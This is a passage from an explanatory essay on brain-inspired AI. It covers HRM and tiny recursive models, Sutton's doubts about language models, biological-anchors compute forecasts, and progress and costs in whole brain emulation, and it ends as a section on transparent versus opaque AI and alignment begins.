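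These results are consistent with something brain-like having helped, since the outer loop is a form of recurrence, one of the three features that HRM's makers took from the brain. But engineers had already put loops around transformers in a design called the Universal Transformer, so nobody needed new neuroscience to find the idea.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) went further and removed both the hierarchy and the biological reasoning. Its Tiny Recursive Model uses one small network instead of two and treats the two states as a current answer and working notes. With 7 million parameters, it reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1. A 5-million-parameter version solved 87.4% of very hard Sudoku puzzles, against HRM's 55%. Restoring the second network cut that score to 82.4%. Restoring HRM's shortened form of backpropagation, which the HRM paper had defended as closer to biology, cut it to 56.5%,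 the largest loss from any part of HRM's design.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, trace a substantial part of the Tiny Recursive Model's own score on that benchmark to solving many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote.

Later work also casts doubt on the description of HRM as a slow planner paired with a fast worker. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a looped transformer with a single state slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku. They then replaced HRM's states with states from other puzzles to see which ones carried the solution. In Sudoku, the slow module held the developing answer. In mazes, the route was mainly in the fast module until the final steps, the opposite of what the labels suggest. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that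 HRM can fail a Sudoku with only one empty cell, and attributes this to a violation of the design's assumption that the model's states settle at a stable point. It also finds that HRM seems to guess an answer and can get stuck on a wrong one.

### The hierarchy in language models

The best evidence for the hierarchy comes from HRM's own makers. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a billion-parameter version on language and compared it with transformers that used the same amount of computation. It also changed the training method so that each model learned to predict only the answers to questions, not the questions themselves, and could look at the whole question at once.

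Those two changes raised an ordinary transformer's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 40.6% to 53.2%. Switching to HRM raised it again to 60.7%. On school maths problems, the two changes to training added about 27 points and HRM another 9. So the architecture helped, but less than the training changes, which had nothing to do with the brain. Wang and colleagues did not test HRM above a billion parameters, so its advantage may not hold at the sizes that companies use.

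An outside test found less benefit from separate slow and fast states. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained looped language models on 336 billion tokens with and without the two states, keeping the parameters and computation equal. The two states raised scores by more than a point on three of ten tests and lowered them by more than a point on three others. On one set of maths problems, the score fell from 29.2% to 22%. But their version used the same module to update both states, whereas HRM-Text has two modules, so separate modules might still help. They also had not yet repeated the runs to see how much the scores vary by chance.

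The hierarchy looks unnecessary for puzzles, and its value for language is still in dispute. Neither result quite fits Sutton's prediction of an early advantage that disappears with scale. On the puzzles, the hierarchy hardly helped to begin with.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

People have often used Sutton's essay to justify scaling up language models. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this in a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether such models are an example of his lesson. He said they clearly use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected them to run out of human data, and systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Language models would then be among the methods that lose out under the bitter lesson because they rely on human knowledge.

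This is a stricter standard than the one he applied in 2019, when he praised speech recognition for learning from huge training sets that people had supplied. A language model's knowledge also comes from data rather than from rules written by engineers. Sutton's newer objection concerns how much such data exists and what a model can learn from it. He told Patel that a model trained on text learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and that it has no goal by which to tell good actions from bad ones.

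Patel suggested starting with a language model and then letting it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that in practice it had always turned out badly, because researchers get locked into the approach based on human knowledge. Go is the best precedent for his view. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself, and beat the version that had played Lee 100 games to none.

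So far, results in mathematics support Patel's view. The models that solved open problems in 2026 started from human text and then improved through practice on tasks with checkable answers. Sutton had already said in the interview that mathematics is different, because a machine can work out the consequences of assumptions without observing anything, but has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. The results therefore weaken his claim that language models are a bad starting point, but don't settle how well these models can learn from the physical world.

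Sutton wants AI to learn as animals do, by trying things and seeing what follows, and he told Patel that squirrels do not go to school. When Patel objected that no animal can go to the moon, Sutton answered that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. Patel then argued that people have to learn many complicated skills, such as hunting seals, by imitating their elders. Sutton accepted that imitation matters to human culture but thought it a small addition to what all animals share. His alternative to language models draws more on animals than those models do, but it draws on their behavior, which psychologists can study without a map of their neurons.

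## The brain as a measure of computation: the biological anchors forecast

The biological anchors forecast of 2020 used the brain only as a benchmark, taking it as proof that a limited number of signals per second is enough for general intelligence. Bostrom had used the brain to estimate the hardware needed in 1997, but he looked to neuroscience for the software. The 2020 forecast also used the brain to estimate how much computation training the software would take.

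### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, looked for a part of the brain whose job a program could already do. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and reasoned in three steps:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second.
2. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.
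3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching all of it takes about 10^14 instructions per second.

The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that other brain tissue does as much computing for its size as the retina. The result also depends on whether the scaling uses size or neuron count. Moravec puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and give 10^12.

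Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Its special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, which supports the estimate only if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec thought this was plausible, but nobody had measured it.

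Moravec argued that AI had stalled from 1960 to 1990 because researchers' programs ran at about a million instructions per second throughout, and that it would improve as researchers got faster machines. He reasoned that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer just to imitate one person, so he estimated when enough computing power for a human mind would cost about $1,000, and arrived at the 2020s.

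Moravec expected robots to learn most of what they knew. Factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would process large training sets and copy the results into many robots. AI companies now train and distribute models in much the same way. But Moravec based his forecast date on the price of running a mind, without estimating the total cost of training one. In a published exchange, Hanson and Moravec (1998), he also proposed building robots in stages that roughly paralleled the evolution of the human brain.

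### Carlsmith's range

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. He reviewed the evidence, consulted more than 30 experts, and compared four methods of estimating the answer.

He relied most on counting the brain's signals. His colleague Ajeya Cotra explained the central estimate to Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing may be worth 1 to 10 FLOP, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. There are about 1,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, so computation inside neurons matters little unless each neuron needs more than 1,000 times as much as a synapse.

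Carlsmith gave less weight to Moravec's method because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain, and because researchers are unsure how much computation it takes to reproduce everything the retina does. Estimates based on some neural network models of retinal cells were higher.

A third method sets an upper limit using Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If the equivalent of one FLOP requires erasing at least one bit, that is also the upper limit on the brain's FLOP/s. The fourth method, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, is based on how much information the brain's parts can exchange.

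He found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and put the probability that the task requires more than 10^21 below 10%. These are estimates of how much computation would be enough, since a well-designed program might need far less than a brain does.

In 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could already perform 10^14 FLOP/s, so Moravec's hardware forecast was roughly on course. But as Carlsmith stressed, the right software might be very hard to create. Training a model also takes far more computation than running it. One image recognition network took 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more.

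### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra's forecast focused on training. She released it as a draft in September 2020 and warned that its numbers were "very much in flux" (Cotra, in *Draft report on AI timelines*). She tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together make the world economy grow about ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Cotra thought such a model could be somewhat less capable than a person overall.

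Cotra made six guesses, which she called biological anchors, about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. The lifetime anchor counts what one brain computes while a child grows up. It would be about right if programmers could write a learning algorithm as good as a baby's. The evolution anchor assumes they would have to repeat the search that produced the baby's algorithm, so it counts the computation of all human ancestors since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, and that they computed on average about as much as a nematode worm, or a few thousand FLOP/s each. Together they would have performed about 10^41 FLOP over 1.2 billion years.

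Three anchors start from the size of the brain and apply scaling laws for artificial neural networks. Cotra assumed a network that does about ten times as much computation as the brain per second of experience, partly because engineers' designs are often less efficient than evolution's. Eyes, for example, are more compact than cameras and have better resolution.

The three network anchors differ in their horizon, which is how long a model has to act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. A language model can get feedback on every word, whereas a model playing the video game StarCraft may have to wait until the end of a ten-minute match. The formula is

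training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × number of examples × seconds per example.

If a model uses 10^16 FLOP per second and trains on 2 × 10^13 examples (round figures close to Cotra's), training takes 2 × 10^29 FLOP when each example lasts a second, 7 × 10^32 when each lasts an hour, and 6 × 10^36 when each lasts a year.

The genome anchor combines ideas from the others. It assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which developers find by training instead of evolution's trial and error, with examples that last years. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists the medians and weights:

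| Anchor | Median FLOP, using 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Network, horizon of days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part and had attracted almost all the criticism. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because AI models had always taken longer than people to learn a task. She lowered the weight on the genome anchor because developers did not build models that way, and the attempts she had looked at had not worked well. She also lowered the weight on estimates implying that a transformative model was already cheap to build, reasoning that somebody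 would have built one if it cost only a million dollars. Equal weights gave a similar median but quite different probabilities for the next five or ten years.

### One human lifetime of computation

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP by adulthood, which is the lifetime anchor. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about a third of that. Google's language model PaLM exceeded it in 2022, with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training.

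In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, and wrote that training computation grows 3.6-fold a year. Four years of growth at that rate after PaLM gives about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026, or the computation of some 400 human lifetimes.

PaLM was not a human-level AI, so one lifetime of brain computation was not enough with the methods of 2022. This was consistent with Cotra's forecast, in which the median for the lifetime anchor was 10^28, ten thousand times the raw count. She set the median higher because engineered systems tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and because somebody should already have built a transformative model if the raw count were enough.

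Cotra stated every requirement in terms of 2020 methods, so a comparison with the other anchors has to account for better algorithms. Effective computation does this by counting improvements in algorithms as extra hardware. Alexander estimates that it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year. Starting from GPT-3, six years of growth at that rate gives about 5 × 10^29 FLOP. This would put today's leading models well past the lifetime anchor but about 200 times short of the lowest network anchor, which seems reasonable for models that can prove famous theorems but still make poor judgements in office work.

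### From computation to dates

Cotra projected three trends to estimate when developers could afford the training. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed limits on how far algorithms could improve and prices could fall.

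Together, these rates multiply effective computation by about 2.5 a year. The middle network anchor, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP, requires 10^11 times as much computation as GPT-3 used. At that rate, closing the gap takes about 28 years, until 2048. This simple calculation ignores the limits and the early rise in spending, but its result is close to the full model's. The full model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and Cotra rounded her median to 2050.

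### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". As Alexander summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that engineers rarely solve a problem the way nature does, so the resources nature uses are a poor guide to what engineers will need. Cars do not have leg muscles, and telescopes form images as eyes do but on a vastly different scale. An AI will run on some particular algorithm, and there is no reason to expect that algorithm to be about as efficient as the brain's. On this argument the evolution anchor is even harder to defend, because worms eating one another have little in common with scientists working on a problem.

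Yudkowsky also used Go to challenge Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, somebody with 2006 methods should have been able to match AlphaGo, which came about ten years later, using only 8 to 16 times as much computation. But in 2006 Hinton and a colleague were only starting to publish a way to train deep networks effectively, and extra computation couldn't easily have replaced methods that nobody had invented yet.

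Defenders of the anchors can reply that the brain still helps to set a limit. Epoch AI calls training a single huge model an unusually brute-force approach, so the date when such training becomes affordable is a "soft upper bound" on the date of transformative AI. If somebody finds a more efficient method, AI arrives sooner. The bound is soft because the brain shows only that a system of its size can be intelligent, and training might not produce such a system. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy pointed out on his blog Cold Takes that developers might lack the data for some crucial tasks, or some tasks might be impossible to learn by trial and error.

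This reply works for someone who treats 2050 as an upper bound, but Cotra used it as her median. If brute force would succeed by 2050 and thousands of researchers are looking for something better, the best guess should be earlier than 2050. Yudkowsky made this argument too, and so far he looks right about the date. But Alexander points out that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, and that existing methods improved faster than Cotra had assumed.

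### Which inputs were wrong

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that in 2020 she had put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported that she had raised this to 35% and moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She had come to think that a lower level of ability would be enough to transform the world and that training on short tasks might produce it. AI had also progressed surprisingly fast, and none of these reasons came from new evidence about the brain.

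By then, Hoffmann and colleagues had found that large networks should train on more data than Cotra had assumed. If an AI must be as large as a brain, this means more computation and a later date. But a reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* drew the opposite conclusion. An animal can get more data only by living longer or taking it in faster, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be if data were more plentiful. A much smaller network could then reach the same level by training on more data, and the brain's FLOP/s would be a poor guide to the size of an AI.

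Alexander's retrospective traces most of the error in Cotra's dates to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%, a threefold improvement. Her estimates of spending and prices were close, though she did not allow for longer training runs. With the resulting growth in effective compute of 10.7 times a year, the shortcut that gave 2048 gives 2031 instead. Alexander puts the growth forecast by Cotra and by a later version of her model at 3.6 times a year, which would give 2040.

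Cotra took her rate mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test. That adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 30% and 200%. Most of the rest is probably because the test was easy by later standards and left less room for improvement than the hardest tasks. Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. In 2022 another reader of her revision asked about newer data that suggested a doubling every year.

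Alexander reports that the estimates barely change if one drops the stranger anchors and keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. He couldn't tell whether the average of the anchors came out well because the method was sound or because Cotra was lucky.

Tom Davidson published a later version of the model in 2023. When John Crox updated its figures in 2025, its date for general AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander notes that the new date matches current opinion, but this agreement is weak confirmation because the same recent progress shaped both the updated figures and the opinion.

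### Blueprint and benchmark

In 2005 Kurzweil used the brain both as a benchmark for hardware and as a blueprint for software. A rough count of the brain's operations was enough for the benchmark, but the blueprint required knowing which operations the brain performs and how they fit together.

A benchmark can therefore be very inaccurate and still be useful. If effective computation grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, an estimate that is ten times too high delays the forecast by two and a half years. If it grows by a factor of 10.7, the delay is about one year. The top of Carlsmith's range is ten thousand times the bottom, but at these rates the difference amounts to only four to ten years. By contrast, a machine built from a blueprint with one important error may not work at all, and no trend can be used to predict how long the repair will take.

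The brain did fare better as a measure of computation than as a design to copy. The hardware Kurzweil predicted arrived close to schedule, but the brain science he predicted did not. Cotra was right to bet on training ever larger networks. Her main mistake was about algorithms, and others could find and correct it with new measurements, without knowing more about the brain. Karnofsky still thought neuroscience might inspire a breakthrough that let AI learn with much less trial and error than Cotra had assumed.

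Moravec's simpler benchmark may also prove closer to the truth than Cotra's median, although he did not count all the computation needed for training. That omission made his forecast date earlier, but he partly offset it by assuming a machine that cost about $1,000. AI companies were willing to spend vastly more to train a single model that millions of people could use.

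## What is left of emulation first in 2026

Whole brain emulation requires much more from neuroscience than a count of the brain's operations. Some AI safety researchers had hoped it would arrive before any other human-level AI, but nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm. Emulation research has made progress, but mainly in animals with fewer than a million neurons.

### Worms, fish, flies and mice

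Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The work consists of recording neurons in a living animal, mapping their wiring after the animal dies, and building a model that fits both the recordings and the map.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | About 300 | About ten complete connectomes | About half | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
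| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | More than 70,000 | Circuits for eye movement and swimming |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands | About 127,000 neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, partly checked | About a million | Whole cortex, with much of the wiring assumed |

Each animal is hard to record for different reasons. Schons (2026) reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second. Because of this movement, researchers have recorded less than a third of the neurons in a freely moving worm. Air-filled breathing tubes scatter light in the fly's brain. In mice, microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. The best zebrafish recordings cover most of the brain but take about one reading a second,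 roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons.

A wiring map also leaves out some of the signals between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in a worm's head and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses.

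Another team trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without modeling the worms' biology. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity at most about 20 seconds ahead. If errors kept shrinking at the same rate with more data, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The fly model, published by Philip Shiu and colleagues in 2024, comes closest to covering a whole brain. It uses the connectome to determine which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. The team fitted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and set it so that sugar-sensing neurons would drive a neuron controlling a feeding muscle about as hard as in a real fly. The model got 91% of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming right, which is good evidence that wiring alone explains a lot about simple reflexes. But its neurons stay silent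 unless something stimulates them, and it includes no hormones or learning.

### Why most models cannot learn

In most brain models the connection strengths stay fixed while the model runs. A real brain changes them constantly, over seconds, hours and weeks, and long-term memory depends on those changes. To add learning to a model, researchers would have to know the rules by which each kind of synapse changes.

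A scan can't show those rules, because microscopes that resolve synapses work on dead tissue and so capture a single moment. A perfect scan of the two-connection chain from the opening section would show strengths of 3 and 0.5, but not whether the chain learns by backpropagation or by Hebb's rule, which can change the same strengths in opposite directions. Researchers can watch living neurons change in a dish, but neurons may behave differently there than in a brain.

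*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for Zanichelli and colleagues' report, leaves learning out of its minimum requirements for an emulation. Those requirements are nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring, varied cell types and realistic timing. A model that cannot form a memory could therefore qualify as a minimal emulation. That limitation may be acceptable for studying how a fly feeds, but it would defeat the purpose of copying a safety researcher who has to work on a problem for years.

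### The virtual fly of March 2026

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that the emulation had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and repeated the company's claim that this was the first such system to produce several behaviours.

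Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress" and a first step, and credits other scientists' connectome and brain models. Eon's figures are close to those of Shiu's 2024 model. Shiu, who co-wrote Zanichelli and colleagues' report, owns shares in Eon, as the report's website discloses.

"Complete" is a generous description, since a model with 125,000 neurons covers about 90% of the female fly's brain. That is the threshold for a "whole brain" in Zanichelli and colleagues' report, but below the 95% threshold on their website. An earlier project had also connected a wiring-based model of only the fly's visual system to a simulated body, which used it to follow another fly.

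Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a simulated brain is accurate. *The digital sphinx* tested whether a worm's brain could control a fly's body. After training by reinforcement learning, this deliberately absurd combination moved convincingly. One of the paper's reviewers took its main purpose to be rebutting Eon and called the company's talk of "brain uploading" deceptive. The criticism applies to Eon's fly only to the extent that trained components, rather than the fly's wiring, produce its movements. A stricter test would silence one neuron in the model and check whether the virtual fly fails in the same way as a real fly without that neuron. Shiu and colleagues made comparisons of this kind for feeding, though their model had no body.

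### What a human brain would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that mapping a mouse's brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the software's tracing errors would cost another $7–21 billion. Schons thinks three advances have changed this:

- Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show synapses.
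- Protein barcodes give each neuron its own combination of colours, which makes it easier to follow.
- PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, reduces the human correction work about 80-fold.

Schons writes that a mouse brain map is now possible in about five years for $100 million, but also that the first would cost in the low hundreds of millions. The higher figure is easier to believe, because the Wellcome Trust's correction costs divided by 80 still come to about $90–260 million, not including imaging.

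He multiplies by 1,000 to reach about $100 billion for the first human connectome at current equipment prices. He expects the first human emulation by the late 2040s for only tens of billions, so his forecast relies on equipment becoming much cheaper. He expects an emulated fly or young fish within three to eight years, and a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion. He warns that costs could easily be ten times higher and that human emulation could arrive 20 to 50 years later than he forecasts.

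The Allen Institute, which Paul Allen co-founded, gave similar dates in May 2026, but this is not independent support because its scientist Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the report that Schons led. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, has an even later median estimate of 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*.

Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. A composite would not have the memories or character of a person chosen for good judgement, which removes much of the appeal of early emulations for safety.

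### Why emulation would probably come too late

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is a 2026 memo from the forum LessWrong, whose author posts as djbinder according to the news aggregator PulseAugur. The argument of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* runs as follows:

1. Emulation will not arrive before general AI.
2. Even with general AI's help, it would take about another year or more.
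3. Each emulation would then need 10,000 to 40,000 top AI chips, so AI would do the same work far more cheaply.
4. Money spent on emulation now would therefore change little.

The author used Anthropic's model Claude extensively for the rough calculations and the writing, and labels the appendices as Claude's work, so the technical figures need checking against other sources.

The claim about order is the strongest. The author expects general AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, whereas Schons puts a generic human emulation more than 20 years away. Funding on the scale of today's AI investment could bring emulation forward, but nobody is offering it.

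The delay between general AI and brain emulation comes from physical work that software can't skip. Laboratory-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can test how they learn. The memo allows 3 to 12 months for finding the learning rules, 2 to 4 for checking the method on mice and 2 to 4 for scanning a person. These add up to 7 to 20 months, and even the low end is slightly more than the memo's most optimistic total of six months. Schons doubts that AI can equally speed up dozens of laboratory steps that depend on one another, so the work could take much longer.

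The chip estimate holds up. The website for Zanichelli and colleagues' report puts the memory needed for a human brain at 1 to 3 petabytes. An H100, the chip the memo uses as its unit, holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model would take 12,500 to 37,500 of them. With newer 288-gigabyte chips, it would take about 3,500 to 10,400. But according to the memo, the underlying figures leave out long-term learning, which would need more memory.

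At $2 an hour for each chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. The author thinks an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed, so an hour of its thinking would cost at least $8,000, compared with $200 for a highly skilled worker. Speed is limited because all the chips must synchronise after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. At ten times human speed, they would have to finish each step in 10 microseconds, but the arithmetic for the neurons alone takes about 11.

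This greatly weakens the old arms-race argument. At five times human speed, a four-year lead would give Salamon's project 20 years of safety work instead of 4,000. No existing simulation comes close to even that speed. The human-scale simulation on about 14,000 GPUs ran far slower than real time, and its makers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan.

A simpler emulation might be much faster. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough to match the brain, while Zanichelli and colleagues' website gives about 10^19 for a human-scale simulation. Somebody could try to close that gap by training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. The memo's author expects this to work for a few seconds of behaviour, but doubts it would preserve how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years.

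The author also questions whether an emulation would be more trustworthy than other AI. Drugs and small genetic differences can change a person's character, so a slightly inaccurate copy might behave as if drunk. The author adds that researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model. This argument is less convincing, because an emulation would also be software and its owners could inspect every simulated neuron, though researchers do have much more practice with language models.

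### Pausing AI so that emulation can catch up

If general AI arrives first and keeps improving, emulations are unlikely to matter. The memo's best case for them is therefore a worldwide pause in AI development long enough to build them.

The author estimates that spending $100 million now would bring emulation forward by only about nine days. If general AI is five years away, all the field's work until then might bring emulation forward by one month, and $100 million would pay for about 30% of that work.

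Those nine days would matter only if the pause collapsed during them. Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months, and the money saves Δ months. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is roughly

h·Δ·e^(−hT).

This is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). With Δ = 0.3 and T = 12, that is 0.9%. The author lowers this to 0.3%, because the timing is unlikely to be ideal, and multiplies it by three guesses: a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10% chance of a pause if they are, and a ten-percentage-point reduction in the risk of an existential catastrophe. By this estimate, $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million.

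People working for a pause would reject some of these guesses. Putting both chances at 50% would make the benefit 25 times as large. The calculation also assumes that AI can already do most of the emulation research when the pause begins. If governments stopped AI development earlier, emulation might take decades, but early funding could also save more time. For example, saving one year out of twenty would give a maximum of 1.8%, twice the memo's 0.9%. The value of funding emulation therefore depends much more on how likely a pause is, and how likely copies of people are to help, than on when the pause begins.

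### A day sooner, or a small chance of five years

At the 2011 workshop, fear of hastening AI tipped the participants against speeding up emulation. The memo's author thinks $100 million spent on emulation would bring general AI forward by less than a day, with a range from 0.2 to 4 days.

The estimate multiplies two guesses: that neuroscience contributes about 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7% of the world's annual spending on the relevant neuroscience. The product is 0.2% of a year's progress, or 0.8 days. The 3% rests partly on a list of major innovations in deep learning. The memo counts only two of them, the idea of a neural network and the convolutional network, as depending strongly on neuroscience.

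An average speedup of one day could include a small chance of a much larger one. The memo also considers a 20% chance per decade of a neuroscience discovery that brings AI forward by five years, a figure its author considers generous. On that assumption, $100 million would have about a 1 in 700 chance of causing the discovery. The average speedup is still only two or three days, but participants in the 2011 workshop worried about exactly this kind of discovery. Funding emulation might also be riskier than funding typical neuroscience, because emulation requires knowing the brain's learning rules, which an AI developer could borrow.

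Those rules would be worth less to a developer now than they seemed in 2011, because backpropagation works well. The danger has shrunk mainly because AI developers found what they needed elsewhere, not because emulation research has become safer.

The expected order of arrival has also changed. In 2011 the main question was whether a push for emulation would produce neuromorphic AI instead. Now, even with such a push, de novo AI would most likely arrive first.

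### Those who disagree

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes the danger more seriously. It accepts that a complete human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be quite bad, and that a project making progress is much more likely to end up in that range. If the memo's estimates are right, most of that range is less dangerous than the post assumes and less useful to AI safety than supporters of emulation hope.

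One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mostly agreed but thought mapping whole brains was beneficial. The exception makes sense, because a wiring map doesn't reveal the brain's learning rules. For the same reason, a map alone would not produce an emulation that can learn.

Others still hoped in 2023 that emulation could make AI safer. At a workshop that year by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, the researcher known as davidad presented a plan for uploading people. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed the plan with an organiser who thought it "huge if true". Among other things, they discussed whether the need to barcode neurons would block it.

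Barcoding has advanced since then. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the non-profit E11 Bio labelled neurons with combinations of 18 proteins, which made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. The demonstration covered about 0.01 cubic millimetres, roughly 1/45,000 of a mouse's brain. It removes some of the doubt about mapping, but the learning rules are still missing and emulation is still behind AI.

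Schons began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks from advanced AI. In 2026 he wrote that he was less certain it would help because AI was moving so fast, and he now puts more weight on its value for science and medicine. He thinks that about $100 million could pay for the data needed to emulate a fly or a young fish. The memo estimates that the same sum would buy nine days' progress towards a human emulation, so a funder's decision depends largely on whether the aim is to understand brains or to make AI safer.

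## Building before understanding: what it changed for alignment

One early plan for making AI safe was to copy a human brain. Another assumed that programmers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, and so would know what goals their machine had. With training, developers instead produce a capable model first and then try to find out how it works. This has changed the practice of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

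### Transparent and opaque AI

In his 2010 open letter, Kurzweil wrote that engineering uses principles "that are understood", as aviation uses Bernoulli's principle. On that view, the builders of an AI would know a good deal about it by the time it existed.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon assumed something similar in *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, writing that developing AI "will require progress" in reverse-engineering the brain, among other grand scientific projects. A reader replied that it might not.

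Their own categories allowed for that reply, since they included both transparent AI, which its programmers largely understand, and opaque AI, which its programmers do not understand well. Many of the reinforcement learners of the time counted as transparent. The same reader pointed out that somebody might create an opaque AI before anyone understood general intelligence, which is roughly what happened.

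Muehlhauser and Salamon illustrated opaque AI with a messy collection of modules, perhaps written by different teams in different programming languages. Programmers would still have written every part of such a system, whereas a language model's connection strengths are produced by a training program. That program would count as transparent, since its programmers understand it well, but they cannot interpret the connection strengths it produces.

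### Stated goals, proofs and designed-in values

Safety researchers had good reasons to prefer transparent AI. Its programmers could state its goal as a formula that gives every outcome o a value U(o), and have the program choose the action a with the highest expected value,

Σ P(o|a) × U(o),

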